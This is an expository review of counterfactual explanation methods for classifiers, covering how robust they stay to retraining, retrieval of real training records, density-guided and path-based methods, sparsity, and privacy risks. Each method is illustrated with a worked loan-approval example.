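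Invalidation rates were often very high for generators that only minimise distance. On Taiwanese credit data, new starting weights invalidated 72% to 78% of the counterfactuals from two such generators, and removing one example invalidated 27% to 30%. The highest rate was 94%, for a gradient search on recordings of brain activity.

Two generators that also try to stay near the data generally did better, but neither eliminated the problem. One adds a penalty for leaving the data, and its rates were between 11% and 54%. The autoencoder method of Pawelczyk and colleagues had rates between 0 and 35%, and on four of the six datasets its counterfactuals were further from the query than those of any other method tested. On HELOC its rates were 5% and 15%, slightly worse than the 4% and 11% of a plain gradient search that doesn't use the data, even though its counterfactuals were four times as far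 from the query. The gradient search probably benefited from its step size, since it tries larger and larger balls until the label flips and so tends to overshoot the boundary.

A counterfactual farther from the query is not necessarily farther from the decision boundary. After crossing a straight boundary, a point that continues in the same direction keeps getting farther from it. But a deep network's boundary folds, and Black and colleagues prove that even with one hidden layer, moving away from one part of the boundary can bring a point closer to another. In their data, the distance between query and counterfactual explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation.

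Stable Neighbor Search starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly, so that a slight shift in the weights is less likely to flip the prediction. In practice, it maximises the network's average confidence along the straight line from the origin to the candidate. This objective has no term for closeness to the data. Invalidation never exceeded 16% with this method, and it was zero on HELOC.

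### Density or distance from the boundary?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces the fragility of optimal counterfactuals to their position close to a decision boundary. For the lender, we can separate this cause from the shortage of data. Let $m$ be a counterfactual's score under the original rule and $e=x_2-x_1$ its deviation from the diagonal. A retrained rule that differs by $b(x_2-x_1)$ gives it the score

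$$m+b\,e.$$

On the diagonal $e$ is zero, so no value of $b$ can do harm. But retraining will usually shift the cut-off a little as well, and $(0,0)$ has no margin because $m$ is also zero there. If the new rule requires a score of 0.1, it refuses the average customer. Density does not measure this risk. If incomes follow a normal distribution, $(0,0)$ is the densest point on the plane, and if the lender used to approve everyone above the average, it is also where approved customers are densest. At $(0.5,0.5)$ the density is only 12% lower, and both rules give a score of 1.

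A high score doesn't make a counterfactual off the diagonal reliable, either. At $(0.32,-1.66)$ the original model was 99% confident, but the rule with weights $(1,1)$ gives $-1.34$, which is a refusal. Someone who kept going in that direction would have to reach $(3,-3)$ to be approved under both rules, which is ten times as far from the applicant as the first crossing.

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, build their method, DensityFlow, on the idea that models disagree most where data are scarce. Their theoretical argument uses a bound for a counterfactual whose average score $\mu$ across plausible models exceeds the threshold $t$. If the scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the probability that a randomly chosen model approves it is at least

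$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\mu-t)^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and a margin $\mu-t$ of 0.1, the guarantee is 50%. Halving $\sigma$ raises it to 80%, and tripling the margin instead raises it to 90%. As the margin shrinks to zero, so does the guarantee, however closely the models agree. The guarantee depends on density only through the assumption that $\sigma$ is smaller in denser regions. On four datasets, disagreement tended to be higher where density was lower, but only weakly. The rank correlation between low density and disagreement was about 0.2, and the variance in the sparsest fifth of cases was 1.6 to 2 times that in the densest fifth.

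To estimate density, DensityFlow trains a classifier on the real classes plus an extra class of uniform random noise. At its optimum, the classifier's probability for class $k$ at a point $x$ is proportional to the density $p(x\mid k)$ times the class's frequency, and its probability for noise is proportional to a constant. The difference between the two raw scores is therefore $\log p(x\mid k)$ plus a constant. A second network learns to move each query along a smooth path into the desired class. Its training penalizes long paths and endpoints where this difference is too low. Finally, Tan and colleagues query the models that must assign the counterfactual to the desired class and use the outputs to adjust both networks.

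They used seven models, ranging from nearest neighbours to neural networks. The table gives the average share of these models that put a counterfactual in the desired class, for the full method and for the method with one part removed.

| Dataset | Full DensityFlow | No density term | No adjustment to the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 90.1% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Blood (repeat donors) | 66.2% | 49.5% | 53.1% |
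| COMPAS (reoffending) | 72.9% | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| HELOC (credit) | 75.7% | 71.8% | 73.4% |

The density term improved results on every dataset, by 4 to 17 points. On HELOC, however, the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and a rival method did slightly better than the full DensityFlow. The counterfactuals were tested on the same seven models that the method had adjusted to, so these results are little evidence of how well they would work on a model that the bank trains next year.

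*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) tests counterfactuals on models that its method had not used. The baseline, PPCEF, requires counterfactuals to have the desired class and a high density but does not account for retraining. On HELOC with logistic regression, 99.6% of its counterfactuals were valid for the original model, and they lay closer to real examples of the target class than those of any other method. After retraining with additional data, only 42% were still valid. If retraining moves the boundary to either side at random, a point just across it should stay valid about half the time, so these points were probably very close to the boundary. With a neural network, 80% stayed valid after retraining with additional data and 65% after training on a separate sample.

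The new method, CROCE, trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and averages their probabilities for the desired class at every training example. It then learns how dense the data are at each value of this average, and searches only where the average is at least a chosen threshold. For the neural network on HELOC, a threshold of 0.7 raised survival on the separate sample from 65% to 93%. The counterfactuals were about as close to real examples as the baseline's, but 22% further from the query. With logistic regression, survival rose to nearly 100%, but the counterfactuals were almost twice as far from the query and also further from the data.

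Kostrzewa and colleagues also varied the density weight and the agreement threshold separately, using neural networks on HELOC and a diabetes dataset. Multiplying the density weight by twenty raised survival on the separate sample by at most 5.5 points, while raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 added 4 to 12 points. So once a search stays among the data, increasing the density weight adds little robustness, and further gains come mainly from moving to where the models agree. However, all the retrained models learned from the same population. If the bank's customers change, agreement among the 40 models may be a poor guide to the next model's decisions.

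## Why is the nearest training point on the manifold by construction?

DensityFlow and CROCE have to estimate where the data lie before they can restrict a search to that region. The lender could skip the estimate by showing the refused applicant a real customer from its records. The usual choice is her nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training example that the model puts in the other class.

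### How retrieval works

The lender runs its model on every training example and keeps those the model approves. It may then drop any the model approved by mistake, meaning customers the lender had refused. It returns the remaining example closest to the query.

Suppose this search returns a customer at $(0.1, 0.05)$. Her score is $0.4-0.1=0.3$, so the model approves her, and her spending is 0.05 below her income, only half the usual deviation from the diagonal. Her distance from the applicant is

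$$\sqrt{1.1^2+1.05^2}\approx 1.52,$$

more than three times the 0.447 of the closest counterfactual at $(-0.6,-1.2)$.

Real records mix numbers with categories, so the search needs a distance that handles both. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, add up one term per feature:

$$d_F(a,b)=\begin{cases}|a-b|/\mathrm{range}(F) & \text{if } F \text{ is numerical,}\\ 1 & \text{if } F \text{ is categorical and } a\neq b,\\ 0 & \text{if } F \text{ is categorical and } a=b.\end{cases}$$

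The range is the gap between the largest and smallest values in the training set. If incomes run from £10,000 to £210,000, a rise of £15,000 adds 0.075 to the distance. Going from unemployed to employed adds 1, as much as moving from the lowest income to the highest, so the search strongly favours customers who match the applicant on categories. A single customer earning £1,010,000 would reduce the distance added by the £15,000 rise to 0.015. Wachter and colleagues chose the median absolute deviation to avoid this sensitivity to extreme values. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), who present the R package *counterfactuals*, note that the formula is the older Gower distance without its division by the number of features, which doesn't affect which example is closest. Their package can also return several of the nearest examples.

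After retrieving a neighbour, NICE normally copies only some of its features into the query. Brughmans and colleagues call the version that stops at retrieval NICE(none). NICE(none) closely resembles a search in *The What-If Tool* (2019), an interactive program for probing models. Given a refused applicant, that search finds the most similar person who got a loan. To measure distance, the What-If Tool divides numerical differences by the standard deviation. When two examples differ in a categorical feature, it adds the probability that two random examples share a value for that feature. If 90% of customers are employed and 10% are not, a mismatch in employment adds $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, whereas a mismatch in a feature with ten equally common values adds only 0.1.

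The other difference is that the What-If Tool keeps misclassified examples, while NICE(none) drops them. Suppose the lender's records also contained a customer at $(-0.2,-0.4)$. She is below average on both features and the lender refused her, but her score is exactly 0, so the model approves her. She is at distance 1 from the applicant, closer than the customer at $(0.1,0.05)$, so a search that keeps misclassified examples would return her. Brughmans and colleagues argue that a model's predictions are better justified around examples it classifies correctly, and that another model trained on the same data is more likely to agree about them. That holds for these two customers, since the lender's alternative rule, $x_1+x_2\ge 0$, approves the one at $(0.1,0.05)$ but refuses the one at $(-0.2,-0.4)$.

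In a demonstration of *The What-If Tool* on US census data, a neural network predicted that a person with capital gains of $3,411 earned less than $50,000 a year. The most similar person in the higher-income class was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. Yet raising the first person's gains to $20,000 also flipped the prediction. The network had learned to associate small gains, but not zero gains, with low incomes. About 90% of people in the data have zero gains. Comparing the person with a real neighbour revealed this pattern, which a user who tried only larger gains would have missed.

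### Validity and coverage

A retrieved counterfactual is always valid, because the search has already run the model on that point. The search also succeeds for every query as long as the records contain at least one example of the target class that passes the filter, which is why Brughmans and colleagues guarantee 100% coverage.

Stricter filters can undo this. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025) introduces CONFETTI, which explains classifications of several signals recorded over time. It accepts a neighbour only if the model's confidence in its class is high enough, and returns no explanation if none qualifies. For the lender, 99% confidence requires a score of 4.6. If incomes follow a normal distribution, only about 1% of customers reach that score, and a file of 100 customers has about a one-in-three chance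 of containing none of them.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, filter for robustness to retraining. They keep only training examples that stay in the target class under every change to the model's parameters up to a chosen size. Suppose the lender's two weights and its cut-off can each shift by 0.5. The worst case for the customer at $(0.1,0.05)$ is then

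$$0.3-0.5\,(0.1+0.05)-0.5=-0.275,$$

so she drops out. On the diagonal, the first customers to pass are at $(0.5,0.5)$. The method finds a counterfactual whenever at least one example passes, and Jiang and colleagues always found one in their experiments.

### Why a training point lies in the support

*Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) gives a short proof, credited to Cover and Hart, that a random draw lies in the support with probability 1. By definition, any point outside the support has a ball around it with zero probability. Inside that ball is a smaller one that still contains the point and has a rational centre and radius. There are only countably many such balls (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and countably many sets of probability zero still have probability zero when combined. These balls cover everything outside the support, so a draw lands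 there with probability zero. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) uses this result to justify studying predictions only at points in the support.

The proof doesn't require the distribution to have a density, or anyone to know its shape. If customers lay exactly on the diagonal, every training example would lie there too, even if nobody knew about the diagonal. The result covers all the training examples at once, so it still holds after the search picks one for its closeness to the query. The choice of distance affects which example the search returns, but every example is in the support. For instance, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, search for neighbours among the embeddings from an image classifier's second-to-last layer. A training image's embedding comes from a picture that a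 person can look at, while a point that gradient search constructs in the same space may match no picture.

Belonging to the support means very little to the lender, though, because with normally distributed data even $(1,2.5)$ belongs to it. A more useful guarantee is that if a region has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ training examples falls in it is at most $np$. Only about one customer in five hundred million is at least six standard deviations off the diagonal, as the counterfactual at $(-0.6,-1.2)$ is. With the records of 10,000 customers, the chance that any selection rule picks someone that far off is therefore at most 1 in 50,000.

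The model affects retrieval only through the classes it assigns to the training examples. If two models agree on the class of a query and of every training example, the query has the same nearest unlike neighbour under both, however much the models differ elsewhere. Artelt and Hammer prove a similar result for their plausible counterfactuals, the closest points of the desired class above a density threshold. The plausible counterfactual is the same for all classifiers that never err on the distribution, and depends only on the data. Retrieval is therefore stable across models that agree on these classes, but the applicant cannot learn from the neighbour at $(0.1,0.05)$ whether spending more helps or hurts under the model.

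### Real but unusual customers

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) retrieves the nearest training example with a different label, and claims that this guarantees a realistic and interpretable counterfactual. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports. The least dense part of a distribution, containing 5% of the probability, still receives 5% of draws on average, so about 500 of the lender's 10,000 customers are atypical in this sense. The bound $np$ is uninformative here because it exceeds 1.

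Nor is the nearest unlike neighbour a random draw. The search looks for approved customers as close as possible to a refused one, which favours people near the boundary who are unusual for their class. On the lender's boundary, a customer whose spending differs from her income by $e$ is at $(e,2e)$, and her distance from the applicant is

$$\sqrt{(1+e)^2+(1+2e)^2}.$$

This distance is 1.41 on the diagonal, 1 at two deviations below it, and 0.81 at three. So among the customers the model only just approves, those furthest below the diagonal are closest to the applicant. The lender refused people who were below average on both features, so dropping misclassified examples removes these customers.

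Jiang and colleagues used the Local Outlier Factor to measure how isolated their counterfactuals were. Ordinary points score about 1, and isolated points score higher. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the nearest training examples of the target class averaged 1.30, compared with 3.05 for a plain gradient search. On census incomes they averaged 1.34, slightly worse than the gradient search at 1.29. Requiring the census examples to withstand large changes to the model raised their average to 2.78, perhaps because only unusual people were far enough from the decision boundary.

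The lender could exclude unusual customers by setting a minimum density for the target class, but it would then need a density model after all. Tan and colleagues also warn that a high threshold restricts the search to the core of the class, which can make the counterfactual more distant or unreachable.

### Errors in the records

Some methods look for a different recorded label instead of a different prediction. *DisCERN* (2021) and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* both choose neighbours this way. This makes them vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose 1% of the lender's 10,000 labels are wrong. About 2,400 customers have an income within half a standard deviation of the applicant's. The lender refused nearly all of them, so about 24 are wrongly recorded as approved. Each of these 24 is closer to the applicant than the customer at $(0.1,0.05)$, so the search would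 almost certainly return a mislabelled customer.

The same effect helps clean data. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) compares the language model BERT's prediction for a new example with the label of the closest training example, and treats a disagreement as a sign that the training label may be wrong. A baseline that ranked training examples by their loss had to go through about 65% of the data to do as well.

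Searching by predicted class avoids such errors if the model hasn't learned them. The lender's linear rule rejects all 24 of these customers, so none of them can be returned as a counterfactual. But a classifier that copies the label of the closest training example would approve all of them. They would also pass a filter that removes misclassified examples, because the prediction matches the incorrect label. Flexible models that fit their training data almost perfectly can also memorise such errors.

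Searching held-out examples largely solves this problem. They come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are just as certain to lie in the support, but the model never saw them in training and cannot have memorised their labels. *The What-If Tool*, for instance, drew its census example from 500 test points. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) uses the same idea to find errors. It trains several classifiers on one part of the data and uses them to check the labels in the rest. The lender would have to give up some training data or search a smaller set, where the nearest neighbour is usually further away.

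Held-out examples don't help if the features are wrong. The theorem is about the distribution that produced the records, which may differ from the distribution of people. Suppose a customer with low income and spending left the income field blank, and the lender filled it with the average. Her record is then at $(0,-1)$, ten deviations off the diagonal. The model gives it a score of 2 and approves it, and it is only 1 away from the applicant. A search that keeps misclassified examples could well return this record, even though no real customer has these features. The calculation that showed such a record to be practically impossible assumed that the features followed the distribution of real customers.

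The premise can also fail when the training data is old. If the lender's records date from ten years ago, each may describe a real customer accurately, but prices and wages have changed since. A combination of income and spending that was common then may be rare among today's applicants, and held-out examples from the same file would be equally out of date.

### Paths through real customers

Even an accurate record of a typical customer may describe someone the applicant cannot become. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) argues that methods which produce realistic, low-cost counterfactuals often recommend changes a person cannot make, such as changing race to get a job offer. *DisCERN* also acknowledges that nobody can act on some differences between a query and its neighbour, but suggests that finding them may still expose an unfair practice.

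In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) describe a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double her salary, which may be hard unless she first gains new skills. They therefore want both the counterfactual and the path to it to be feasible. In one of their illustrations, two candidates lie among real data. An empty gap separates the closer one from the query, while a chain of real examples leads to the other. Plain retrieval would return the closer candidate, but Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the other.

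FACE measures the length of a path $\gamma$ as

$$\int_\gamma f\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,|\gamma'(t)|\,dt,$$

where $p$ is the data density and $f$ is a function that grows as density falls, such as $-\log p$. Crossing an empty region therefore costs more than covering the same distance among the data. To find short paths, FACE builds a network in which each training example is a node. It links two examples $x_i$ and $x_j$ if they are no more than $\epsilon$ apart, and gives the link a cost based on the estimated density $\hat p$ at its midpoint:

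$$w_{ij}=f\!\left(\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\right)\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

The possible endpoints are training examples that the model assigns to the target class with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the query to one of them. The user can remove links that represent impossible changes, such as a fall in age, or changes that the person concerned refuses to make, such as a divorce.

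On the lender's data, we compare the customer at $(0.1,0.05)$ with the faulty record at $(0,-1)$. We scale the density so that its peak is 1, which keeps $-\log p$ from going negative, and choose $\epsilon$ large enough to link both points directly to the applicant. The link to the real customer has its midpoint close to the diagonal and a weight of 0.21. The link to the faulty record is shorter, but its midpoint is five standard deviations off the diagonal, so its weight is 12.8. FACE would therefore avoid the faulty record here. If the lender had filled in many missing incomes, however, the false records would form a line of their own, and the estimated density along that line would be high.

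FACE's results depend heavily on its settings. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested it on an artificial dataset, starting with strict settings and relaxing them until it found a counterfactual. One version links each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours within a distance limit. It found no counterfactual with $k=2$ and a limit of 0.25, one that they considered good with $k=4$ and a limit of 0.35, and a bad one with $k=10$ and a limit of 0.80. They also applied FACE to two images of a handwritten zero, with eight as the target. The paths passed smoothly through other zeros before reaching an eight.

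A chain of real examples is limited evidence of feasibility, because each step leads to a different customer and the lender's records don't show whether anyone has ever moved from one customer's profile to the next. Two people with similar salaries may have very different qualifications that the lender never recorded. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to find out how well the suggested changes match the changes people really make.

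FACE can return only training examples, which Artelt and Hammer consider a major drawback where data are sparse. Suppose the lender had no customers with incomes between $-0.5$ and $0.1$. With links no longer than 0.3, FACE couldn't cross the gap and would return nothing, although plain retrieval would still find the customer at $(0.1,0.05)$. Gaps become harder to avoid as the number of unrelated features grows. Ten customers could cover ten income brackets, but covering every combination of ten brackets in ten features would take ten billion customers. Far fewer are needed when the features move together, as the lender's do.

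Large datasets also cause memory problems. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that a common implementation of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of training examples. For 100,000 customers, that is ten billion entries, or about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Its experiments therefore used only a sample of the data, which widens the gaps between examples. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the path step by step, using only the data needed around each point.

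Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, keep the density-weighted path but no longer restrict it to training examples. They fit a density model, then search the whole feature space for a short path of straight segments that avoids sparse regions. The path can cross a gap between customers, and the explanation doesn't expose anyone's record. But the path's endpoint is again a constructed point, so whether it resembles a real customer depends on how good the density model is.

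## What does a real training point cost, and can it be edited?

The approved customer at $(0.1,0.05)$ is 1.52 away from the refused applicant, while the closest counterfactual is 0.447 away. Most of the extra distance comes from the shape of the data, since the nearest approved point on the diagonal, $(0,0)$, is 1.41 away. The remaining distance, roughly 0.11, comes from gaps between customers, which the lender could narrow by collecting more records. In a dataset with many features, these gaps can account for most of the extra distance.

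### Distance and dimension

Suppose $n$ customers fill a unit cube evenly in $d$ dimensions. This means that the lender records $d$ unrelated features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller cube with side $s$ has volume $s^d$ and holds $ns^d$ customers on average, so a cube that we expect to hold exactly one has side

$$s=n^{-1/d}.$$

With 10,000 customers, $s$ is 0.01 for two features, 0.40 for ten and 0.63 for twenty. So with twenty features, a cube centred on the query must span 63% of each feature's range before we can expect it to contain one customer. That customer may differ from the query in every feature by almost a third of the feature's range.

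She also works as a counterfactual only if the model approves her. If it approves half of all customers, we replace $n$ by $n/2$, but with twenty features this only raises $s$ from 0.63 to 0.65. Collecting more data has just as little effect, because to halve $s$ the lender needs $2^d$ times as many customers, which is four times as many for two features and about a million times as many for twenty.

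Real features are usually related, so these figures are usually too pessimistic. The gaps between customers depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent directions in which they vary. If two underlying quantities determine all twenty features, the customers lie on a two-dimensional surface, and the gaps shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, just as they would with two features. The lender's 1,000 readings that are zero for every customer add nothing to the distance between any two customers, so the nearest approved customer stays 1.52 away. But those readings reduce the distance to the closest counterfactual to 0.122, so the nearest approved customer is twelve times as far away as the counterfactual instead of three times.

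*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports distances on four datasets for a method that retrieves a nearby training record from the target class and for the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, which generates a point. On HELOC, which has 23 features and about 10,000 records, the retrieved records were 0.84 from the query on average and the generated points 0.07. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the averages were 0.39 and 0.01. On two datasets of census incomes, the retrieved records were only two to two and a half times as far away as the generated points. These ratios probably overstate how much farther away real records are, because the gradient search treated categories as ordinary numbers and could stop partway between two of them.

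### Few real pairs differ in only one or two features

A real neighbour also tends to differ from the query in nearly every numerical feature, since two people seldom have exactly the same income or debt. Keane and Smyth illustrate the problem with an imaginary app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The query is an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. One case under the limit is identical except that the man took an hour and a half. Another is a woman who drank six and a half units over three hours after a full meal. Both cases could come from the records, but the man could easily use only the first, because the second differs in four features and he can't tell which of them mattered.

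To find out how common the useful kind of partner is, Keane and Smyth compared every case with every case of a different class in each of 20 standard datasets, and counted the pairs that differed in at most two features. The share of such pairs rounded to zero in 17 datasets, was 0.3% in two others, and was 1.5% in the blood-alcohol data. In the German credit application data, which has 20 features, almost all of the 177,000 pairs differed in more than four features.

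These percentages understate how many cases could get a sparse explanation, because they are shares of all pairs. Suppose a lender has 1,000 refused and 1,000 approved customers, which makes a million unlike pairs. If every refused customer had exactly one approved partner who differed in at most two features, those 1,000 pairs would be only 0.1% of the total, yet the lender could give every refused customer a sparse explanation. Keane and Smyth therefore also counted the cases with at least one such partner, which averaged about 11% across five datasets.

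The count of pairs also required exact matches, so incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 counted as different, while in the count of cases, values within 1% or 2% of each other counted as equal. Together, the two changes make a large difference for the abalone dataset, which describes shellfish. Its share of suitable pairs rounds to zero, but just over a fifth of its cases have a suitable partner with a tolerance of 2%. Even so, the 11% figure means that a system restricted to real records could not give a sparse explanation for about nine cases in ten.

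### Reusing the differences between known pairs

Keane and Smyth use the few suitable pairs as templates for new counterfactuals. Suppose the app classifies another man as over the limit, who weighs 75 kg and drank five units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the records contain no suitable partner for him. The method finds the most similar case that does have a partner, here the 80 kg man, whose partner differs from him only in drinking time. The new counterfactual keeps the query's weight, gender, meal and units, and takes the partner's drinking time of an hour and a half. Counterfactuals built this way differ from the query in at most two features.

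The resulting counterfactual may not be valid, so the method runs the model on it to check. If the model still classifies the man as over the limit, an adaptation step tries the drinking times of other cases under the limit, starting with those most similar to the query, until the class changes or the cases run out. In tests on the five datasets, copying from the partner alone raised the share of queries with a sparse counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and adaptation raised it to just under 94%. For a dataset of 6,400 wines, the share rose from 6% to almost 90%.

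The constructed counterfactuals were only a little further from the query than the natural ones. After the first step, the distance from query to counterfactual was about 1.2 times the average distance within the natural pairs, and after adaptation it was about 1.1 times. When both steps produced a valid counterfactual and Keane and Smyth kept the closer one, the average distance was below the natural distance on all five datasets.

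Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, extended the method from the single most similar pair to the $k$ most similar ones. Each pair supplies its own features to change, so the search has more candidates. They also made the validity test stricter. The earlier method accepted any change of class, but the new one requires the counterfactual to land in the same class as the partner whose values it copied, which matters when there are more than two classes. Coverage rose above 80% on all ten datasets once $k$ was large enough, and on average it almost doubled compared with the earlier method.

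Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, this implies that the earlier method covered only about half of the queries in these tests, compared with 94% the year before. Some of the datasets were different, the validity test was harder to pass, and Smyth and Keane limited the number of stored pairs to twice the number of test queries. The 94% therefore seems to depend a good deal on the conditions of the first experiment.

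Both papers argue that these counterfactuals are plausible because every value in them occurs in a real case. A generator that interpolates might produce a counterfactual in which a house would sell for more with 2.32 bedrooms, which can't happen when the values are copied from real houses. Smyth and Keane go further and consider the usual measures of whether a point fits the data distribution irrelevant to their method. But copying only some of a neighbour's values can easily produce a combination that no real case has.

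### Copying features until the class changes

NICE, an algorithm by Brughmans and colleagues, makes such a hybrid counterfactual from the query and its nearest unlike neighbour. They had in mind settings like Belgian customs, which processes about 9.5 declarations a second and would need an explanation for each one a model flags.

The algorithm lists the features in which the query and the neighbour differ. For each one, it makes a candidate by copying the neighbour's value into the query. It scores the candidates with a reward function and keeps the best. If the model gives this candidate the desired class, the search ends. Otherwise, the next round starts from this candidate and tries each of the remaining features. In the worst case, the search copies every differing feature and recreates the neighbour, which is valid, so the search always returns a valid counterfactual.

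Brughmans and colleagues illustrate this with six features, three of which already match between the query and its neighbour. In the first round, NICE tries changing the second, third and fifth features one at a time and keeps the change to the fifth, but the class stays the same. In the second round, it tries the second and third, and the change to the second flips the class. The hybrid takes the neighbour's values for the second and fifth features and keeps the query's value for the third. With $m$ differing features, NICE tries at most $m(m+1)/2$ candidates, or 21 if all six features differ.

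Users choose between three reward functions. For each candidate, let $\Delta s$ be the rise in the model's score for the desired class, $\Delta d$ the increase in distance from the query, and $\Delta e$ the increase in the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which serves as a rough measure of distance from the data. All three are relative to the best candidate of the previous round. The rewards are

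$$R_{\text{sparsity}}=\Delta s,\qquad R_{\text{proximity}}=\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta d},\qquad R_{\text{plausibility}}=-\,\Delta s\,\Delta e.$$

The sparsity version takes the step that raises the score most, to try to keep the number of steps small. The proximity version takes the step that raises the score most per unit of distance. The plausibility version looks for a step that both raises the score and lowers the autoencoder's error.

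For the lender's applicant at $(-1,-1)$ and her neighbour at $(0.1,0.05)$, there are two candidates in the first round. Copying income gives $(0.1,-1)$ with a score of

$$4(0.1)-2(-1)=2.4,$$

up from $-2$. Copying spending gives $(-1,0.05)$ with a score of $-4.1$, which is worse than where she started. Both the sparsity and the proximity version choose income, find that the model approves, and stop.

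The result is a very implausible customer. Her spending is 1.1 below her income, which is eleven times the usual deviation from the diagonal. The closest counterfactual, found without using the data, was only six deviations off. NICE does worse here because it copies the neighbour's full income, when a smaller rise would have been enough. Each of the two values comes from a real person, but the theorem that training examples lie in the support applies only to whole records.

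The plausibility version of NICE returns the real neighbour, but only through a quirk of its reward formula. Both candidates lie far off the diagonal, so a well-trained autoencoder should give both a larger error. Copying income raises the score and the error, which makes the reward negative. Copying spending lowers the score and raises the error. Both changes count as negative, so their product is a positive reward. As the formula stands, NICE therefore copies spending first. The prediction is still a refusal, so NICE then copies income as well, which completes the neighbour.

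Brughmans and colleagues expect a hybrid to have a larger autoencoder error than either of the real records it combines. The size of the difference should depend on how the features are related. If the lender also recorded how long people had lived at their address, and this was unrelated to income, copying only one of the two values would do no harm, because any two common values would also be common together.

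When features do move together, one possible repair is to keep copying the neighbour's values after the class changes. Dandl and colleagues added an option to their software that continues until it has recreated the neighbour, then returns every valid hybrid found along the way. They note that later hybrids change more features and lie further from the query, but may be more plausible. For the lender's applicant, this option would return both $(0.1,-1)$ and $(0.1,0.05)$, and someone would still need a way to tell that the second is the better explanation.

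### Moving straight towards the neighbour

The lender could instead change both features together, by moving the applicant along the straight line to her neighbour and stopping as soon as the model approves. After a fraction $t$ of the way she is at $(-1+1.1t,\,-1+1.05t)$, and her score is

$$4(-1+1.1t)-2(-1+1.05t)=-2+2.3t.$$

This reaches zero at $t\approx 0.87$, near $(-0.04,-0.09)$. The point is 1.32 from the applicant, 13% closer than the real neighbour, and only 0.4 standard deviations off the diagonal. The table compares it with the other counterfactuals for the same applicant. The last column shows the result under the lender's alternative rule, $x_1+x_2\ge 0$.

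| Counterfactual | Distance from applicant | Features changed | Deviations off the diagonal | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest point, $(-0.6,-1.2)$ | 0.45 | 2 | 6 | refuses |
| Only income copied, $(0.1,-1)$ | 1.10 | 1 | 11 | refuses |
| Straight line, $(-0.04,-0.09)$ | 1.32 | 2 | 0.4 | refuses |
| Real neighbour, $(0.1,0.05)$ | 1.52 | 2 | 0.5 | approves |

Moving along the straight line keeps the applicant near the data. Stopping exactly at the boundary shortens the move but leaves no margin if the model changes, and the alternative rule gives that point a score of about $-0.13$. If she continued a little further along the line, both rules would approve her before she reached the neighbour.

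The line stays near the data because the lender's customers themselves lie along a line. If they lay along a curve, a straight path between two of them would cut across the inside of the bend. Take customers on a circle of radius 1, with the query and the neighbour a quarter of the way round from each other. The midpoint of the straight path is then 0.29 from the nearest customer. If they are at opposite ends of the circle, the midpoint is the centre, which is as far as possible from everybody. For two points a short distance $L$ apart on a curve of radius $r$, the gap at the midpoint is about

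$$\frac{L^2}{8r},$$

so halving the distance to the neighbour makes the gap four times smaller. Interpolation is therefore safest when the neighbour is close, and for that the data need a low intrinsic dimension or a very large number of records.

Even without any curvature, the straight path may cross an empty region between two groups of customers. This is a serious problem because a classifier often puts its boundary in such a region, and the search stops at the boundary. The program also has to switch categorical features at some point on the path, which brings back the problem of copying one feature without the others.

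### Whose record is it?

Returning the neighbour unedited avoids all of these problems, but it shows the applicant somebody else's record. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) introduced the explanation linkage attack, in which someone combines a retrieved counterfactual with outside information to find out whose record it is. An earlier paper by Brughmans and colleagues, including David Martens, had mentioned the disclosure of no private data as an advantage of counterfactual explanations.

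Goethals (2024) gives this example in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*. Lisa is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000, and a bank refuses her credit. The nearest approved customer is Fiona, who is 24, single, lives in Antwerp and earns $60,000. Without mentioning Fiona, the bank tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa can add these differences to her own details to recover Fiona's whole record, since any feature the explanation leaves out must be the same for both women. If a voter list then shows that only one of the bank's customers is a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp, Lisa has learned Fiona's salary and relationship status.

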